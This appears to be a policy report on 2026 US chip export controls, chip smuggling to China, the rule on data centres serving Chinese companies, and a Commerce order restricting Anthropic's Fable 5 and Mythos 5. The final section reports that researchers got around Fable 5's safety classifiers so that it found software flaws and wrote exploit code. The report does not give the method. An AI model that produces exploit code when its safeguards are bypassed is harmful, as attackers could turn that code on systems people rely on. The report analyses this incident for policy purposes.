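Nvidia's reported sales do not fit easily with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. At an assumed $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000, close to the 90,000 that nine companies would have at 10,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may therefore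 have been stock that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold in China, or the estimate may be too high.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why. The United States had issued new chip controls the previous day, but Beijing's import limits would have been reason enough, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to sit in a warehouse.

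| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| American policy | Licence required from April 2025; government promised approvals in July 2025 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Payment to the US government | 15 per cent of revenue | 25 per cent import tariff |
| Known sales | About $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 | Up to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |
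| Chinese policy | Officials discouraged purchases | About 10,000 chips per company allowed into the mainland |

### Buyers with empty offices

About two dozen Chinese companies had permission to buy or handle H200s by November 2026, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business could each buy tens of thousands. The Commerce Department had approved New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters who visited its registered address found an unfinished office in a Beijing industrial park, and the park's managers had never heard of the company.

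Corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS had blacklisted in 2024. A second approved company, Maginfra, also had an apparently unused office, and analysts connected the company to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Other approved companies had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

BIS replied that it reviews every application for security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers during the year. An empty office does not prove that anyone diverted a chip, and small server assemblers may work elsewhere. But the January rule relied on exporters to vet their Chinese customers, and visiting the registered address is one of the simplest checks. The suspended subsidiaries rule might also have covered some of these companies, if their blacklisted owners held at least half the shares.

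### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings: new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and a longer truce, but nothing on chips.

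The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Bessent announced in September that it would run until 10 January 2027 while the two sides looked for "a bigger deal" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He said that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. China planned to lower tariffs on American food, medical equipment and raw materials (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). It formally extended its side of the truce on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026), including its pause on the rare-earth curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

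On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, which requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for chip shipments to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

China's first response was angry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on it, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

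But Beijing did not take an easy opportunity to retaliate. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November. On 24 November the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, described the extension to Global Times as a sign of goodwill. It lasts only two months, whereas the previous suspension lasted a year, so Beijing can reconsider soon after the truce expires.

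The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but did not settle the dispute. According to China Money Network, Trump appeared willing to let American companies go on selling older chips to China, but not the most advanced ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in the same report that officials in Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more. That would explain why China protected its relationship with the president while condemning his Commerce Department. Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting of the year for December, when the Group of 20 leaders gather in Miami.

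### The arguments for selling

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports one of his arguments, that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market at home. Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of their work, and as long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Washington can cut them off.

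Beijing understands this argument too, which weakens it. China let its largest companies have enough H200s to ease their shortages and held back the rest so that Huawei would still have customers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, concludes that the chips came too late for Nvidia to recover the market. Huang could answer that American controls pushed China into this policy, and they surely made it more urgent. But Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls began in 2022, and it continued to protect that industry after Washington loosened them.

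Supporters also argue that Chinese sales pay for American research, but Nvidia's accounts make this hard to believe. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, so these sales contributed about 2 per cent. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, three times its operating expenses. Its August outlook had assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China. Huang has put the potential Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which would be a substantial gain for shareholders, but Nvidia is not short of money for research.

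### The arguments against selling

Opponents of the sales argue that China has the engineers, data and electricity for frontier AI but lacks compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Huang's company wanted to sell to them, so the Chinese developers' own statements are more useful.

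Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute. A month later, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research.

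The H200s could have eased that shortage considerably. If Reuters' figure is right, the stock in Hong Kong was 50 percent larger than Huawei's estimated 2025 output of about 400,000 AI chips.

Beijing has left 600,000 good chips in storage, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed its companies needed only more compute to reach the frontier. This is the best evidence against the view that compute is the only constraint. China's leaders seem to have decided that a domestic chip industry is worth a few years of slower AI development. DeepSeek and Alibaba do face a shortage, but their government is willing to prolong it. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which limits how much this policy slows them and is one reason Washington turned its attention to remote access in November.

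The decision to sell did less damage to the United States than opponents feared, but mainly because China declined most of the chips on offer. If Beijing had approved the imports, China could have bought far more compute under American licences than it could then make itself. Washington could not have taken those chips back if the truce had failed.

### Congress and the president's freedom to bargain

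Several bills would make such offers harder. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to give American customers first refusal before selling advanced chips to China or other embargoed countries. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text, which they released the day before Trump announced the H200 decision. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would order the Commerce Department to spend 30 months refusing China any chip better than those it could already buy.

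The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons by giving Congress 30 days to review a proposed sale to China and vote to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026. Its practical effect might be modest, because a president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale over a veto. The review would at least force the administration to disclose the buyer, which could have exposed a company like New Matrix before it got its licence.

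Limits of this kind would give China less reason to make concessions in exchange for chips, since the president might be unable to deliver them. But Beijing could no longer expect pressure on rare earths to get a chip control lifted, as it did with the H20, because the president could not lift it alone.

Pressure for such limits grew after the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026. In early December, House investigators privately interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about H20 and H200 shipments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said both men would face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for a return to strict controls on the most powerful chips.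 The new Congress takes office in the first week of January, days before the truce expires.

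## Southeast Asia and Brazil: licences against diversion and remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import enough good AI chips can rent them in another country or buy smuggled ones. Much of both the renting and the smuggling has gone through Southeast Asia. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

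### Two gaps in the 2023 controls

The five countries named in 2026 were outside the country groups covered by the October 2023 chip rule, so a Malaysian company could order any number of H100s without a licence, and BIS did not review the order or set conditions on it. If the buyer then sent the chips to China, it broke American law, but enforcement depended on someone detecting the transfer.

The same company could also keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer, which was legal. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to BIS's advice in January 2009, repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS did not anticipate data centres full of chips that China could not buy when it gave this advice.

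*The Wall Street Journal* described one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was to use them. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and the arrangement appears to have been lawful at the time.

Chinese demand was only one reason for the region's data centre boom. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of it went to Johor, the state next to Singapore. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and the state benefited when Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019. American cloud companies are among the largest investors there.

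### How many chips smugglers moved

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies mainly on reported cases, and nobody knows what share of the smuggling those cases represent. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would have provided slightly more computing power than G42's November 2025 licence allowed in total.

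The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, cites experts who thought that smuggling networks had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. That figure is a minimum because the newspaper counted only sales for which it had evidence. At an assumed price of $60,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same rate.

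Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to smuggling, although critics often cite them. In the financial year to January 2025, customers in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue, but Nvidia said that less than 2 per cent of revenue came from products shipped there. International companies often pay through a Singapore office for chips they use elsewhere.

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Court cases have since made that claim very hard to defend, but they cannot show whether the low or high estimates of diversion are more accurate.

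### Prosecutions in Singapore and the United States

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China (Lim, 2025). Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would receive the servers. K. Shanmugam, the law minister, valued the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He also said Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip and not at another country's request, according to Fortune (2025).

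Singapore enforces export controls that many countries have agreed on, but it does not consider itself bound to enforce American ones. However, making a false statement to a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law, so it could prosecute the men without accepting that American rules apply on its territory.

American prosecutors have brought larger cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 of Nvidia's older A100s. On 8 December it announced that the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump announced on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company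 in Southeast Asia. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China.

These cases mostly involved front companies and false paperwork. Tom's Hardware also mentions chips that went missing after an inspection, which is a problem for any system that relies on occasional inspections. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That total covers semiconductor technology in general, and Fortune concluded that the smuggling had not stopped.

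### Megaspeed

Investigators have spent nearly two years trying to determine whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rented out its chips lawfully or passed some of them to China. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that Megaspeed split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

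American officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the capacity of its known data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. In a letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies.

Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that the authorities looked into possible false declarations about server purchases, questioned the chief executive, Alice Huang, and withheld her passport. They suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, its business is lawful and outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation.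 Nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed diverted chips.

The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export restrictions or had pushed for "seemingly illicit sales" to raise its earnings. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.

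The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote-access rule within days of the resignation. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

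### Checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of controlled AI chips sold abroad. The simplest method times a message between the chip and a secure server at a known location:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

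Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server over a fibre link within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could easily reply to a server in Singapore in that time, but the round trip to southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

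Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software as an option for customers. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has described what Nvidia privately told him about its ability to track chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). The technical obstacles therefore seem smaller than the commercial ones. Smugglers will not install optional software. A compulsory check needs some penalty for chips that stop responding, and foreign buyers may suspect that the penalty is a remote off switch. Chinese regulators raised a similar suspicion about the H20 in 2025.

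Location checks would also not stop companies from renting chips remotely. The 2,300 chips in Jakarta would have passed every check while a company in Shanghai was using them.

### The control on data centres that serve Chinese companies

The new rule restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the chips rather than the service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier cannot avoid liability by choosing not to ask.

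Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a TPP of 12,000,000, added up across chips. For the H100, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 (Blackwell), in its fastest format | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent two full racks without triggering the rule, but not three. The Jakarta data centre had almost eight times the permitted amount.

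The threshold of 757 H100s is far too low for training a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. However, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this training, in 2024, used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have much the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

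An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between connected sites. The rule counts together "linked data centres", meaning those whose networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 150 GB300s in Johor and another 100 in a linked data centre in Indonesia, neither site exceeds the threshold, but together they provide 15,000,000 TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

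The licence requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed. If an operator bought chips for Malaysian banks and later rents many of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. For services that began before the rule, the 90-day deadline falls on 17 February 2027.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations. The exemption spares a large, ordinary business from licensing, but it will be difficult to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and cloud companies usually promise not to look at what their customers compute.

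BIS will review applications case by case and does not presume denial, so Chinese companies may keep some of their rented chips if BIS approves. The control applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in Virginia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the government direct authority over remote access.

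The control applies worldwide, including in the United Arab Emirates. G42's exemption of July 2026 did not cancel controls based on how a buyer uses its chips. G42 can order any number of chips for its own customers, but its suppliers need a licence if they know it will rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company.

### Licences for five countries

A second part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS justified this by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A Malaysian bank that wants 50 chips for its own fraud detection now needs a licence, even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

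Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need these licences if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping data centres in Johor while its Malaysian competitors wait for approval. The exclusion has a security rationale, since the US government can punish American companies at home. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five large or fast-growing markets, much as the Diffusion Rule's preference for companies based in allied countries would have done. The exclusion does not cover the control on serving Chinese customers, so Microsoft would still need a licence to do that.

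Chip designers in the five countries face new obstacles too. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. BIS has removed some of the ways to show this when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence. A start-up in Penang may now find it harder to have even a fairly ordinary processor manufactured in Taiwan.

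Brazil's place on the list is surprising, because nearly all known smuggling cases run through Asia. TikTok's plan for a very large data centre in the state of Ceará may have led American officials to look at Brazil more closely. Much of the data centre's work might qualify for the recommender exemption, but its chips would still need a licence to enter the country.

### The threat to governments

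BIS warns in the rule that it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion". Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a worse status under American export rules, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the companies involved. Most export controls put pressure on companies, but with this warning BIS asks governments to police an American rule on their own territory.

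The penalties would affect the five countries differently. Singapore would lose the benefits of being in group A:6 if BIS downgraded it. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have no comparable status to lose, so import restrictions would worry them more. That threat is credible because BIS also conducts the investigations that allow the president to impose tariffs on national security grounds. But Malaysia tests and packages about 13 per cent of the world's chips, some of them for American companies such as Intel, and restricting those imports would raise costs in the United States.

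Pressure of this kind has worked before. On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later Malaysia began to require a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Washington did not issue the draft rule.

Malaysia went further in October 2025, when Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, and the United States set its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. Indonesia and Thailand accepted vaguer language about cooperation on export controls in joint statements with Washington that year. The Malaysian agreement's status has been uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs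 on which it was based.

The licences of November 2026 make promises like Malaysia's less attractive. Malaysia had introduced its own permits and signed an agreement, but Washington still put it on the same list as Brazil, which had done neither. BIS could answer that chips kept reaching China after Malaysia made its promises, so the risk justified licences whatever the Malaysian government had intended. But a government that expects the same treatment either way has less reason to cooperate, so Washington has to rely more on the threat of further penalties. It could strengthen the incentive by stating what a country must do to leave the list.

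### Malaysia accepts part of the rule

Malaysia first responded on 18 November, when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should follow the American rule. His ministry would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

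By December the government was less accommodating. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported on 1 December that Anwar accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors. BIS has almost the opposite priorities, since it excused American companies from the five-country licences and is most concerned about other companies. Anwar's position lets him keep American investment without telling Chinese companies they are unwelcome. However, Malaysia cannot exempt a local or Chinese-owned data centre from an American licence requirement and can only decline to help enforce it.

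Johari also raised a practical objection, telling parliament that Malaysia did not have proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The 2025 permit system covers chips leaving Malaysia, so it does not record those that arrive. His request is reasonable. Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers, and BIS will learn far more from licence applications and the monthly reports on American companies. Washington would lose little by sharing some of that information, and Malaysia would have less of an excuse for inaction.

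According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), Anwar said on 6 December that the matter was "quite worrying" but under control for now, and he had Johari and Amir assess the effects. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Nvidia stops shipments

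Companies reacted faster than governments. Before BIS issued the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen quotes one response in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026): "it will definitely hurt business". After the rule was issued, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

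Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told buyers about the halt. It may last only until the companies work out how to comply, but if it includes American-owned data centres, it goes further than the rule requires. A supplier under investigation has good reason to be overcautious, but the halt also affects customers with no Chinese business.

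Investors expected that cost to be high. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian builder of data-centre infrastructure, fell as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for better guidance and support for companies.

BIS made the rule without first asking for public comments and will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important topics in the comments. It also says that some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of older data centres that served Chinese companies are "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions will want to know whether BIS now thinks they broke the law.

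The truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January, five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. BIS will therefore be considering applications to serve Chinese companies while Trump and Xi negotiate what follows the truce. BIS has promised only to judge each application case by case, so Washington could approve some in exchange for Chinese concessions, as it did with the H20 chip.

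## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls covered chips and, nominally, model weights, but this order covered people who only sent questions to a model running on Anthropic's machines, an arrangement BIS had described in the Diffusion Rule as the safe way to share frontier AI. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models off for everyone. Public access to one of them returned nineteen days later.

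### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already decided that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release. The model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to the machine.

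Attackers could use such a model to break into hospitals or power grids, and defenders could use it to repair those systems first. On 7 April Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders had limited time.

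The White House influenced who could use Mythos before the Commerce Department issued an order. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 companies access, citing concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. At about the same time, the European Union negotiated access to the next version, Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

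On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public worldwide. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. But only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, so officials had some reason to ask what had changed.

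### The letter and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the bypass as serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow bypass that had revealed only minor flaws.

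In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

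Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers do not state their citizenship when they open an account, and they can easily disguise their location, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Many companies had also built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee's request might reach Fable 5 without the employee knowing. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available, apparently including the powerful Mythos Preview.

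The order poorly matched the danger officials described. Its terms would have let any American keep using a model whose safeguards officials thought inadequate, and did not stop Americans from sending the model's answers abroad. The order addressed the whole danger only because Anthropic could not comply without cutting off Americans too.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer could yet make a model whose safeguards were impossible to bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

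Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Foreign attackers therefore lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The department has published no contrary evidence, so Anthropic's account of the bypass is better supported. However, officials did not have those test results on 12 June, and a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors would have been hard to ignore.

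### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has fairly often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had not previously used one to cover nearly every foreigner in the world.

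The letter cited two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when a controlled item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would want a model that is good at breaking into computers. But the regulation covers a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Germans as well.

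It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The deemed-export doctrine covers only the release of technology or source code. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Under the advice on remote computing that BIS had given since 2009, which also covered software, a user abroad was not receiving an export either. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January suggests that members thought BIS had no authority over remote access.

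The government could point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can transfer part of the first model's ability. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rules exclude object code. That comparison is convincing for someone who asks a few questions a day and less so for a laboratory that sends millions, but the government could restrict bulk querying without cutting off everyone else.

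Rozenshtein suggests that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to make or use hacking tools. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the factual point in dispute.

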